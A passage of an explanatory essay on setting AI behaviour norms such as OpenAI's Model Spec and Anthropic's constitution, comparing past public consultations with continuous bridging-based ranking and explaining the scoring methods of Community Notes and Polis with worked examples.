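# Continuous bridging-based public input as an alternative to scheduled consultations on AI behavior

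## How rules for AI behavior are set, and what continuous public input would change

Companies that build large AI models publish collections of AI behavior norms, which are written rules or principles that state how a model should act. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its own a constitution. Microsoft also published a rulebook in September 2026 (Constantin, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, 2026). *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers around the world have begun to write such documents with little independent guidance.

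Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 contains a few hard constraints, including a ban on helping anyone make biological weapons. Anthropic uses the text directly in training (Azar, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*), so its wording can affect everyone who talks to the model. OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: a model should be faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, help people choose and act for themselves, and take care over its work and the people it affects. It kept the norm that the model should approach questions objectively. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) explains that a user or developer can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that wish from what it thinks people want to hear.

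A company has more reason to ask outsiders about norms people disagree on, such as what counts as an objective answer about immigration, than about those almost everyone accepts, such as the rule that a chatbot shouldn't help with a bioweapon.

### Who changes the rules, and when

OpenAI gives every norm a level of authority. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), nobody outside the company can override "root" rules, while users and developers can change many of the defaults below them. The 2026 revision kept these levels but moved individual norms between them. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found that the principle on controlling the side effects of a model's actions had dropped from root to user level, where a user can explicitly override it. Such changes alter what the model may do but rarely make news.

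OpenAI's staff make the decision. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change, and a group drawn from many departments approves the final text. Staff usually make changes in response to public complaints, problems they find in testing, new safety policies and new products. Updates can follow one another quickly. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record one on August 18, partly about how models should relate to teenagers, and the five-value version came out ten weeks later.

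Anthropic has left longer between its main versions, publishing its first constitution in May 2023 and the new one more than two and a half years later. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026) attributes the change partly to Claude's difficulty in applying the old instructions to new situations. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists mostly Anthropic staff as authors, along with several Claude models, and acknowledges contributions from other colleagues and external reviewers.

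OpenAI collects opinions through feedback forms and reads public criticism, and with the October 2026 version it asked people where they disagreed with the balance it had struck. In a sense, a continuous channel for public input already exists. But people who fill in a form cannot see how many others have the same complaint, or whether people of quite different politics share it, and OpenAI's staff decide how much weight each comment gets.

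### Two attempts to ask the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public participation in technology, asked Americans to write principles for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the two organizations recruited 1,002 adults through a survey company, matching the US population in age, gender, income and geography. They screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI because a pilot without that filter had produced poor data.

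Participants used a modified version of Polis, a website where people vote agree, disagree or pass on one another's short statements. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements and required each person to cast 30 votes before adding one. The participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive material and proposals that training could not carry out, which left 275 statements. For example, they dropped a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity, because no change to a constitution would give the model the means to do so.

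Polis sorted the voters into two opinion groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. Huang and colleagues ranked the statements by group-informed consensus, which they call group-aware consensus, a score that is high only when every opinion group tends to agree. They worked down the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number they had counted in Anthropic's existing constitution. They merged overlapping statements by hand and reworded each as an instruction, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful."

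Then they trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half the concepts in the two documents overlapped. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility, including for people with disabilities, and it more often promoted good conduct than prohibited bad conduct. The model trained on it showed less social bias than the other in all nine categories of a standard test and did about equally well in mathematics and language understanding. It leaned no further left or right, but its answers were two or three percentage points less similar to the opinions of every political group, probably because it declined more often to give an opinion.

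This is good evidence that a sample of the public can produce a constitution a company could train on. It is weaker evidence that the public can settle hard questions, because the participants disagreed little. On the researchers' index of polarization, where 0 means everyone votes the same way and 1 means an even split, the median statement scored 0.25, about what a vote of seven to one would give. Many of the winning statements named virtues that few people oppose. The difficulty begins when two virtues conflict, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left those trade-offs to the model. Mowshowitz similarly worries that OpenAI's five values frequently conflict, though few people would object to any of them.

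OpenAI's exercise came closer to the conflicts because it asked about particular answers. The company had already run pilot studies with around 1,000 people, which it mentioned in February 2025. OpenAI's *Collective alignment*, published in August 2025, reports on about 1,000 participants in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where values differ and explained the rankings, but did not comment on the Spec itself.

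OpenAI then asked one of its own reasoning models to rank the same answers as the Spec would require. On average, participants agreed with that ranking about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure may slightly overstate how well the Spec matches people's preferences. OpenAI points out that the ranking model had been trained on human preference data, so that training could have biased its reading of the Spec toward what people like.

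Researchers turned the gaps into proposed amendments, a reasoning model generated some others, and OpenAI decided what to do with them through an internal review. Changes to norms high in the order of authority were the least likely to be adopted. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a software vendor's summary, gives examples of the results. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. Participants also wanted more freedom to have political content tailored, but the company kept its restriction, citing the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. It postponed a decision on allowing erotica for consenting adults, which participants had also supported.

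OpenAI's refusal to allow tailored political content is defensible. Participants judged one answer at a time and were not asked to consider the effects of a model writing such messages for millions of people. But OpenAI alone decided which of their preferences carried dangers they had not considered, and it did not consult them on the final proposals.

OpenAI called the exercise a first iteration. In March 2026 it wrote that it was investing in collective alignment, its name for this line of work, but it gave no date for another round, and no later round is publicly known. Anthropic does not mention a public panel in the acknowledgements of its 2026 constitution.

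### Rounds, open channels and bridging

Both exercises were scheduled rounds, which are public consultations with a start, an end and a fixed set of participants. A company may hold one round or repeat them at intervals. With continuous input, people can propose a norm or rate someone else's at any time, and software updates the results as they do.

An open channel soon fills with more proposals than anyone will read, so it needs a rule for deciding which ones to show first. One such rule is bridging-based ranking, which ranks contributions by the agreement they win across groups that usually disagree, instead of by total votes or engagement. Aviv Ovadya, a technology researcher, introduced the term in *Bridging-Based Ranking* (2022). Ovadya argued that social media feeds built to maximize engagement reward divisive posts, and proposed rewarding posts that bring opposed groups closer. In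 *Bridging Systems* (2023), Ovadya and Luke Thorburn extended the idea to online consultation tools and discussions led by human facilitators.

Suppose a town of 100 people is arguing about its park. Sixty own dogs, and the other 40 are parents of small children and don't own dogs. One proposal would let dogs run free all day, and 57 owners and 3 parents support it, or 60 people. Another would ban dogs completely. It has only 40 supporters, but it starts a furious argument and gets more comments than everything else combined. A third would let dogs run free until nine in the morning and require a leash after that, and 33 owners and 24 parents support it, or 57 people.

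The proposal to let dogs run free wins a majority vote. A feed that ranks by engagement puts the ban at the top because it draws the most replies. Bridging-based ranking picks the nine o'clock rule, the only proposal that more than half of each group supports, though it has three fewer supporters than the vote's winner. The example also shows a weakness of bridging, since a fourth proposal, that the town should keep the park clean, would beat all three without settling the dispute about dogs.

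Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter, uses a bridging rule to decide which short, user-written notes to show on other people's posts. Polis applies a related rule to statements in public consultations. Both infer the groups from how people vote, so neither needs to ask people which group they belong to.

Bridging and continuity are separate choices. Huang and colleagues used a bridging score inside a single round, and a company could also leave a channel open for years and count simple majorities. The proposal here combines the two in an always-open channel where norms rise when usually opposed groups agree on them. No major laboratory is publicly known to set its norms this way.

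Such a channel might update norms more smoothly than scheduled rounds do as people's views change. If opinion about how chatbots should treat teenagers shifted over a year, a round that closed in January would miss the shift, and the next round would show it as a jump. In an open channel, the ratings could change with opinion week by week.

Even if a norm's rating changes smoothly, the norm itself can change abruptly, because its text is either in the document or not. A slowly moving score can cross the threshold for inclusion one day and cross back a week later. The model also has to learn the new text. OpenAI says that training may lag behind changes to the Spec, which it usually writes to describe behavior up to about three months ahead. A channel that recomputes its results every hour would therefore feed a process that takes weeks or months. Too much change would also be a problem in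 itself, since OpenAI wants its Spec to change "without turning into an unstable moving target."

There is little direct evidence on the question. The 2023 and 2025 exercises concerned AI norms, but they recruited their participants, so they reveal little about who would volunteer for a permanent channel or how they would behave after a year in it. Community Notes and Polis have much longer records with volunteers, but Community Notes participants judge whether a note helps the readers of a post, and Polis participants judge whether they agree with a statement about local policy. A bad AI norm can also affect more people than a misleading note on one post, because it can shape a model's answers to everyone who uses it.

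## How Community Notes scores a contribution

Community Notes is the best-known open channel that uses a bridging rule. Twitter launched it in January 2021 as Birdwatch, a pilot for some of its users in the United States, and X now runs it worldwide. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) counted 3.1 million notes and 235 million ratings in the data X had released by October 1, 2026. X's software uses those ratings to determine whether to show a note to everyone who sees the post.

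### From proposal to rating

Suppose someone posts that a city has closed all its libraries. A contributor can write a sentence or two explaining that the city closed two of its eleven branches, with a link to the council's announcement. The contributor also marks the post as potentially misleading or not misleading. X says its own teams cannot edit notes.

Since September 2025, software has been able to propose notes too. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe an interface through which members of the public can run AI note writers. A new writer must pass automatic checks on its trial notes for working links, abuse and opinionated wording. In June 2026, the Community Notes team's own AI writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that reached Helpful status. Human raters still decide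 which of its notes the public sees. The AI writer checks incoming ratings every minute and deletes notes that seem unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three ratings.

Raters choose which notes to rate. They mark each one helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the software records as 1, 0.5 and 0. They can also add tags giving their reasons, such as weak sources or missing the main point. Every note starts with the status Needs More Ratings. Miller and colleagues put the effective minimum at about five ratings for a note to become Not Helpful and ten for it to become Helpful.

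### Separating helpfulness from viewpoint

The simplest way to score a note is to count its helpful ratings. The early pilot came close to this, accepting notes that at least 84% of raters found helpful. Under that rule, a note could pass with little support from one side. If four-fifths of the raters lean one way and all of them find a note helpful, it needs only a fifth of the remaining raters to reach 84%.

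Twitter replaced this rule with matrix factorization, a method that models a table of ratings using a few learned numbers for each rater and each item. In Community Notes, the table has a row for each rater and a column for each note, and almost all of its cells are empty because each person rates only a few notes. Film services have used the same method to predict which films a customer will enjoy. Community Notes uses it to estimate how much of a note's support comes from its raters' viewpoints and exclude that part.

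Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the model, in which the software predicts the rating that rater u will give note n:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

The global intercept, μ, is raters' general tendency to call notes helpful. The rater intercept, i_u, is one person's leniency, and is high for someone who marks nearly everything helpful. The factors f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on the polarity axis, a learned dimension that reflects who tends to agree with whom. Their product raises the predicted rating when both are on the same side of zero and lowers it when they are on opposite sides.

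The note intercept, i_n, is what remains of the note's rating after the model accounts for leniency and viewpoint. Community Notes uses this term alone as the note's helpfulness score for everyone, whereas a film service would add all the terms together to predict what one customer wants.

The model adjusts all these numbers together until its predictions come close to the ratings people gave. Raters who often agree end up near each other on the resulting axis, but the fitting alone doesn't establish what that axis corresponds to in politics.

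A toy example shows what the viewpoint term does, leaving out the real model's penalties on large parameter values. Suppose every rater is at either +1 or −1 on the axis and all are equally lenient, so μ and the rater intercept always add up to a baseline of 0.25. Each rating is either 1 or 0, so a group's average rating is the share of its members who find the note helpful.

On the +1 side, 90% of raters find note P helpful, compared with 10% on the other side. To match these rates, 0.25 + i_n + f_n must equal 0.90 and 0.25 + i_n − f_n must equal 0.10. Adding the two equations cancels the factor and gives an intercept of 0.25, so the factor is 0.40. Viewpoint makes no difference to the ratings of note Q, which 70% of raters on each side find helpful, so its factor is zero and its intercept is 0.45.

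Now suppose that 80% of the raters are on P's side:

| | Note P | Note Q |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from the +1 side | 90% | 70% |
| Helpful ratings from the −1 side | 10% | 70% |
| Helpful ratings overall | 74% | 70% |
| Note factor | 0.40 | 0 |
| Note intercept | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Reaches the 0.40 threshold | No | Yes |

P has a higher raw vote than Q, 74% to 70%, but only Q reaches the intercept of 0.40 that Community Notes requires for Helpful status. Without the viewpoint term, the model would subtract the baseline from each overall result, giving P 0.49 and Q 0.45, so both would pass. With the term, adding more raters from P's side raises P's overall vote but leaves its intercept at 0.25, as long as opinions within each side stay the same.

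### Why the model prefers to explain ratings by viewpoint

The real model has much less to go on. In the data Wojcik and colleagues used, the median note had only four ratings. They dropped notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten, which left an average of 18 ratings per note. With so little data, a model can fit accidents, such as three like-minded people happening to see a note first. The researchers therefore penalized large numbers. The software looks for the values that make the sum of this expression, over all the ratings, as small as possible:

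(actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (μ² + i_u² + i_n²) + 0.03 × (f_u² + f_n²)

The model's loss has three parts. The first grows when predictions are wrong, and the other two grow with the size of the intercepts and factors. Intercepts are penalized five times as heavily as factors. Wojcik and colleagues chose this weighting because they thought showing a bad note was worse than missing a good one. With this weighting, the model explains ratings by viewpoint as far as it can, and only agreement that viewpoint doesn't explain raises a note's intercept.

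Suppose only people at +1 have rated a note, and all of them rated it helpful. Their ratings are 0.75 above the baseline of 0.25. An intercept of 0.75 would explain the gap perfectly, but so would a factor of 0.75, so the result depends on the penalties. With the baseline and the raters' positions held fixed, the fit with the lowest total of error and penalties has a factor of about 0.61 and an intercept of about 0.12, so the note fails even though every rater found it helpful. If both penalties were 0.15, the factor and the intercept would each be about 0.35.

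The penalties also make the threshold stricter than the toy example suggests. With the same baseline and the same 80% majority, they would reduce P's intercept to about 0.21 and Q's to about 0.37. Q would still rank above P, but it would fall short of the 0.40 threshold and would need about 74% support from each side to pass.

This protection is weaker near the middle of the axis. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Gaming Consensus* that the span from −0.5 to 0.5 covers most of the range of real raters. If the unanimous group in the example stood at 0.5 instead of 1, the note's intercept would be 0.31. If the group stood at exactly zero, the factor could not explain any of its ratings, so the intercept would be 0.65 and the note would pass without a rating from either side. A high intercept therefore predicts that both sides would find a note helpful, and the core model can make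 that prediction from the ratings of people in the middle alone.

The model also has only one axis. When Wojcik and colleagues added a second, the typical error on held-out ratings fell only from 0.076 to 0.073, so they left it out, though they expected to add more axes as the number of contributors grew. Selvam and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes at X, confirm that the production system still had one axis in 2026. The factors may therefore capture little of a disagreement that does not follow the main divide, such as one between doctors and patients of all political views.

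### From a score to a public note

In the 2022 version, a note with an intercept of at least 0.40 became Helpful, one at −0.08 or below became Not Helpful, and notes in between kept the status Needs More Ratings. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) reruns the public core model with the same thresholds and penalties.

Even in 2022, the software fitted the model twice. It used the first fit to label notes provisionally, removed raters whose record did not meet its standards, and fitted the model again to the remaining ratings. X has since added more steps, which *COMMUNITYNOTES* (2025) summarizes.

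Pseudo-ratings test how certain a note's score is. The software adds invented ratings to the note, refits the model and measures how far the intercept moves. A few extra ratings can move the intercept a long way if the note has only six real ones, but hardly at all if it has 600. The results give an upper and a lower bound for the intercept, so the system can treat an uncertain score differently from a more certain one with the same value.

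X also runs several versions of the model. Each produces its own intercepts and a provisional status for the notes it covers, and a final step reconciles these into a single status for each note. Researchers who study the system often run only the version named Core, so a note's score in their work may differ from the score that determined its status on X.

Filters based on raters' tags can hold back a note whose intercept is otherwise high enough. If an unusual number of raters tag a note as having poor sources or missing the point, the system can require a higher score before showing it. An average rating doesn't show this pattern, because a rater who objects to the sources and one who dislikes the conclusion both count as zero.

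Other parts of the system look for groups of raters acting together and collect more ratings on notes that are close to becoming Helpful. The software normally locks a note's status after two weeks.

Before then, scores can keep changing. X's documentation on its *Open-source code* says the company runs the scoring as often as possible, each time with the newest data. The model estimates all its numbers together, so a note's score can change even when nobody has rated it since the last run. Ratings on other notes may have changed the positions, on the axis, of the people who rated it.

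Some notes cannot earn Helpful status, even with a high score and wide agreement among raters. Wack and Warren examined the scoring code as it stood on August 20, 2026, and found that both rules that can give a note Helpful status skip any note that describes its post as not misleading. Almost a fifth of all notes do so, and according to X's guide, they are shown only to other raters. The exclusion does not always reflect low ratings. In a sample of posts that users had asked X's chatbot Grok to check, 60.6% of the ratings on such notes were helpful, compared with 50.0% for notes that called a post misleading. X says it plans to make notes of this kind eligible for Helpful status eventually.

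Most notes never get a clear result. Selvam and colleagues counted 1.85 million notes up to January 2025, of which 7.9% had Helpful status, 4.0% had Not Helpful status and 88.1% still needed more ratings. The last figure doesn't measure disagreement, because many notes with that status have been rated by too few people. Miller and colleagues found in June 2026 that 54% of them had fewer than ten ratings.

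Outsiders can check the calculation. X publishes the code along with the notes and ratings, and anyone with a large enough computer can run it. X says the resulting scores and statuses will match those in production at the time of the data. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) used the public code to calculate note intercepts and factors. A rerun cannot show whether the raters were sincere or whether 0.40 was the right threshold. Outsiders can learn much less about how OpenAI weighs the comments on its Model Spec.

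### How Twitter tested the method

Wojcik and colleagues, then at Twitter, tested the model on notes from the pilot. In surveys of Twitter users outside the program, they showed some people a potentially misleading post alone and others the same post with a note. Both groups said whether they agreed with the post's main claim. A third group saw the post and the note and judged whether the note was helpful.

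The December 2021 survey had 7,387 respondents and covered 38 notes drawn from the top choices of eight competing algorithms. People who saw a note chosen by matrix factorization were 41% less likely to agree with the post than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the old 84% rule, the reduction was 22%. Democrats found the matrix factorization notes about three percentage points more helpful than those chosen by the simpler methods, and Republicans about ten points more. The larger gain among Republicans suggests that the earlier rules had worked less well for them, an imbalance a bridging rule should correct.

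But the researchers also used this survey to choose their algorithm, and the best result among several methods tested on the same small set of notes is probably partly luck. In April 2022, a second survey tested the chosen method on 46 new notes with 15,935 respondents. The notes reduced agreement by 26%, less than in the first survey. This figure is more trustworthy, although the set included notes that scored too low for public display, which may have weakened the effect. The researchers found no significant difference in the effect between Democrats and Republicans, and 64% of respondents judged the notes helpful. The second survey included only notes that the new algorithm had scored well, so it could not repeat the comparison with the 84% rule. The evidence that notes change what people believe is therefore stronger than the evidence that bridging chooses better notes than a supermajority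 does.

The researchers found no substantial effect when they asked people whether the post was accurate, rather than whether they agreed with its claim. They suspect that some readers accept that a specific claim is false but still call the post accurate because they feel it expresses a larger truth.

Twitter then ran an experiment on its live service, showing notes to some randomly chosen users and hiding them from others. Those who saw the notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet the annotated posts.

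### Applying the model to AI behavior norms

The equation uses only people, items and ratings, so it can work with proposed norms as easily as with fact-checking notes. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a project that applied it to statements by Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, with "agree" votes in place of helpful ratings. The rater intercept then represented a person's tendency to agree with anything, and the note intercept agreement with a statement regardless of side.

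A norms channel would not need an enormous crowd to get enough data. Anthropic's 2023 exercise collected about 34 votes per statement, nearly twice the 18 ratings per note that Twitter used to develop its model. But the researchers required every participant to cast at least 30 votes. In an open channel, people would choose what to rate, and many proposals might get almost no attention, as many notes do.

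The change from "helpful" to "agree" could do more damage. A note that read only "facts matter" would give readers no information about the city's libraries, so raters on both sides could mark it not helpful. If raters are asked only whether they agree with "AI should be respectful", its vagueness gives them no reason to reject it, so the vague statements that did well in Anthropic's exercise would receive high intercepts here too. To avoid filling up with such statements, a norms channel could ask raters whether a proposal would help a model choose between two particular answers.

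The model also scores each item separately. This suits notes, since a note about libraries doesn't have to be consistent with a note about vaccines, but the norms in a constitution have to work together. "Keep answers short" and "explain every risk" could both win broad support and receive high intercepts, and the scores wouldn't show that they conflict or which should take priority.

A company also can't copy the 0.40 threshold and would have to choose its own. An intercept's size depends on the penalties and on how readily people approve of items in general, and people may agree with proposed norms more readily than they call notes helpful. Twitter could check its choice by testing whether notes made people less likely to believe misleading claims. A similar test would be much harder to design for a norm about how an AI should discuss abortion, because people may disagree about what a good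 result would be.

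## How Polis maps opinion and finds common ground

Polis sorts participants into a few opinion groups, whereas Community Notes places raters along a line. It then looks for statements that every group tends to support. Development began in 2012, and according to *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023), Polis has helped people look for common ground in thousands of conversations related to policy making.

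### What participants and conveners do

*It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) illustrates the participant's screen with a conversation about whether cats or dogs make better pets. The participant sees a card with one statement, such as "Dogs are more social than cats!", and can agree, disagree or pass. They can also add a statement of up to 140 characters in a box below the card. The developers left out reply threads to make it harder to drag a conversation off topic. After each vote the software picks another statement, partly at random, and the participant can stop at any time.

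The convener, the person or body that sets up the conversation, writes the opening question and usually some first statements, so that the first participants have something to vote on. The convener also decides whom to invite, whether new statements appear at once or wait for approval, and whether participants see, while voting, a map of opinion, a simpler list of results, or no results.

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, warn against narrow or leading questions such as "Should we ban all guns?" and prefer broad ones such as "What problems are you facing?" Following that advice, an AI company would ask how a chatbot should talk about elections rather than whether it should refuse to discuss them.

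Their main example is a 2015 conversation about Uber, part of vTaiwan, a Taiwanese public consultation process. Nearly 2,000 people took part, including Uber drivers, taxi drivers and passengers, and about 100 of them wrote almost 200 statements. Moderators removed statements that were unclear, irrelevant or repetitive. Polis also leaves out people who have cast fewer than seven votes, and the final analysis covered 98 statements and 1,238 participants.

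### From votes to a map

Polis keeps the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. It records agree as +1, disagree as −1 and pass as 0. Most cells are empty. Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2022), in *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, report that participants in the Uber conversation voted on an average of 10.6 of the 197 statements, or about 5%.

The next step needs a full table, so Polis fills each empty cell with the average vote on that statement. If 60 people agreed and 40 disagreed, everyone who didn't vote gets 0.2. Grossi (2026) objects in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* that this attributes opinions to people who never expressed them.

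Filling in missing votes with averages also makes people who vote rarely look more moderate than they may be, because most of their row is filled in. To correct for this, Polis multiplies each participant's distance from the center of the map by the square root of the ratio of total statements to statements they voted on. Someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements ends up twice as far from the center. Small and colleagues call their handling of missing votes "somewhat ad hoc."

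With 98 statements, each participant is a point in a space of 98 dimensions. Principal component analysis reduces these to two, which become the axes of the map. The first axis is the direction in which the points are most spread out, and the second is the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining spread.

In the Uber conversation, the first axis separated supporters of Uber from opponents and accounted for 22% of the variance in the votes. The second seemed to reflect attitudes toward regulation and accounted for 6.2%. The map therefore left out almost 72% of the variance. Much of that may have been individual quirks, but the map could also leave out a real disagreement about two or three statements. Grossi also points out that the method was not designed for agree-or-disagree data.

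### From the map to groups

Polis then uses k-means clustering to divide participants into groups. The software places a chosen number of centers on the map and assigns each participant to the nearest one. It then moves each center to the average position of its members, reassigns everyone, and repeats these steps until the groups stop changing.

Polis tries dividing participants into two, three, four and five groups. It compares the results using the silhouette coefficient, which is high when people are close to others in their own group and far from those in the nearest other group. Early in a conversation, a few votes can change which number of groups scores best, so Polis adopts a new number only after it scores best in four recalculations in a row. Each recalculation starts from the previous one, so the groups can depend partly on the order in which votes arrived.

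Polis always looks for at least two groups, so it can split a crowd that has no real divide. This does little harm to the search for common ground, since two groups with the same opinions will support the same statements. But it could mislead a company that took the groups for real factions, particularly because Polis usually finds two. Gelauff found two groups in 85 of 114 conversations.

K-means also assigns each person to a single group, so someone halfway between two camps counts as a full member of one of them. Grossi notes that some people can end up far from their group's center. The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit that documents Polis, accepts that there is no single right way to find groups. In *Opinion Groups*, it defends k-means as predictable and easy to interpret, but admits that the method can find only a limited range of patterns.

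### What sets groups apart and what they share

Polis describes each group by the statements that set it apart. It estimates how likely the group's members are to agree with a statement and divides that by the same estimate for everyone else. If 80 of a group's 100 members agree, compared with 10 of the 50 people outside it, the ratio is about 3.8. Polis multiplies the ratio by a measure of statistical confidence, so that a few votes can't easily put a statement at the top. If a group has no distinctive agreements, Polis shows the statements it is unusually likely to reject.

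The group opposed to Uber stood out for its concern about public safety and unfair competition with taxis. The group in favor stood out for saying that Uber offered better service and already faced enough regulation.

Group-informed consensus, the score Huang and colleagues used to build their public constitution, rewards statements that all groups support. For each group, Polis calculates:

estimated agreement = (agrees + 1) / (votes + 2)

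Polis then multiplies the estimates for all the groups together. Passes count as votes, so they lower the score. The added 1 and 2 keep the estimate cautious when there are few votes. A group that hasn't voted gets an estimate of one-half, and a single agree vote raises it to two-thirds instead of 100%. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* gives the same formula in words. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) prints the estimate with the 1 and the 2 swapped, which must be a mistake because it would give a group with no votes a 200% probability of agreeing.

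Suppose Polis has found one group of 100 people and another of 50, and everyone votes on two statements:

| | Statement A | Statement B |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees in the group of 100 | 80 | 60 |
| Agrees in the group of 50 | 30 | 45 |
| Total agrees | 110 | 105 |
| Estimated agreement, group of 100 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Estimated agreement, group of 50 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Group-informed consensus | 0.47 | 0.53 |

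A has the higher plain count, but B scores higher on group-informed consensus. The formula gives both groups equal weight, so one vote in the smaller group moves its estimate about twice as far as one vote moves the larger group's. A small group can block a statement even if the larger group supports it unanimously. If all 50 members of the smaller group disagreed, the score would be about 0.02.

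The winner also depends on where Polis draws the boundary between groups. If it had divided the same 150 people into two groups of 75, with the supporters of each statement spread as evenly as possible between them, A would have won by 0.53 to 0.48 without anyone changing their vote.

The score also depends on the number of groups. A statement with 80% support in every group scores about 0.64 with two groups and 0.33 with five. If Polis split one group into two, scores would fall across the list even if support stayed the same, so a company couldn't simply adopt every norm that scored above 0.5. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by working down a ranking from a single round.

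In the Uber conversation, both groups agreed that drivers should have liability insurance and that regulation should be fair. Wording made a difference, as opponents of Uber tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers "have bad manners" but did not dispute that taxi service could improve. This is a good reason to let participants write the statements, since someone may find a version that both sides accept. People who disagree about whether a chatbot should give its own view on abortion might agree that it should describe each side in terms its supporters would recognize.

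Small and colleagues believe that a poll with fixed questions could easily have missed these subtleties. They may be right, but they were describing their own software and did not run such a poll for comparison. Some of the agreement was also shallow, since both groups called safety a top priority but disagreed about whether Uber's drivers were safer.

### How Polis differs from Community Notes

Polis and Community Notes both reward agreement across a divide, but they treat lopsided support differently. In the simplified Community Notes model, with every rater at +1 or −1, a note's intercept depends on the average of the two sides' approval rates. An item approved by 100% of one side and 40% of the other, an average of 70%, would therefore rank above one approved by 65% of each side. Polis multiplies the rates, so the evenly supported item ranks higher, at about 0.42 to 0.40.

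Polis and Community Notes also represent viewpoints differently. Community Notes places each rater on a single continuous axis, so a small change in position has a small effect. Polis sorts participants into groups, so a participant near a boundary can switch groups after a few votes, which changes the estimates for both groups. But Polis can identify a third or fourth group, while Community Notes places everyone between two poles.

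An AI norm is more like a Polis statement than a fact-checking note, because it is an opinion about what a model should do, and people who agree on the facts can still reasonably disagree about that. But Polis records only whether people agree with a statement, so it favors vague statements like those that did well in Anthropic's exercise.

Polis also builds a new map for each conversation and recalculates it using only that conversation's votes, while Community Notes estimates a rater's position from their past ratings of notes on all kinds of subjects.

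Starting a new map for each conversation has an advantage for AI norms. A conversation about medical advice could reveal a split between doctors and patients that the single Community Notes axis might miss. But Polis would have no information about how those people had behaved in earlier conversations. A company could also lose the advantage by keeping one conversation open for all its norms, because the map would then mix medical advice with elections and copyright. More of the vote table would also be blank as statements accumulated.

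Polis is no better than Community Notes at settling conflicts between popular norms. Small and colleagues acknowledge that Polis does poorly with questions about ranking or prioritizing, and they propose letting participants mark statements as important to them. Those marks might show that people care more about privacy than about short answers, but they wouldn't show what a model should do when protecting one person's privacy puts someone else in danger.

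### Do participants feel represented?

A different criticism comes from social choice theory, the study of how to turn individual preferences into collective decisions. Halpern and colleagues note that Polis also lists the statements with the most support overall, and that this list can leave almost half the participants unrepresented. If 51% of people agree with one set of statements and 49% with another, every statement on the list can come from the first set. Choosing statements to represent each opinion group reduces the problem but does not guarantee fair representation.

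Halpern and colleagues use a standard called justified representation. Suppose 100 people vote and a summary has room for ten statements. Any ten people who agree with the same statement are enough to claim one place, so at least one of them must agree with something in the summary. This standard does not require the software to sort people into groups, as Polis does.

Venkat (2024), in *The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations*, compared three kinds of summary in a randomized trial with a nationally representative sample. One came from Polis's clustering, another from an algorithm inspired by social choice theory, and the third from an algorithm that tried to keep the statements given for any one perspective from contradicting each other. Participants judged how well the summaries represented their concerns, and the social-choice method consistently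 did better than Polis's. The trial is useful because the people being summarized judged the summaries, but it compared whole summaries, so it can't show whether group-informed consensus picks the wrong statements.

Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026) found similar evidence in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*. They applied several selection rules to American discussions about protest and counted the people who approved of none of the chosen statements. On the two most divisive questions, bridging left out fewer people than choosing the most popular statements did, but usually more than rules designed for fair representation. Their version of bridging scored each statement by its lowest approval rate among self-declared political groups, so the result applies only loosely to Polis. Bridging did best at finding a statement that every political group supported.

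For AI norms, that last result may matter more than whether everyone sees a statement they favor on the list. A summary can represent two camps by including both "a chatbot should give its opinion on abortion when asked" and "a chatbot should never give its opinion on abortion," but a model can't follow both. A social-choice method is a good way for a company to learn what people think. To choose one rule for everyone, though, the company needs to know which proposals both camps would accept.

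## The case for continuous input

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and former digital minister, argues in AI Frontiers' *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (2025) that a few researchers and executives cannot decide for everyone how AI should behave. AI companies publish general principles such as "be helpful," but their staff decide in private what these mean in practice. The same people choose the fix when a model does something unexpected. Tang objects that good behavior depends on the society and the situation. For example, a model that prioritizes free expression may be easier for scammers to use.

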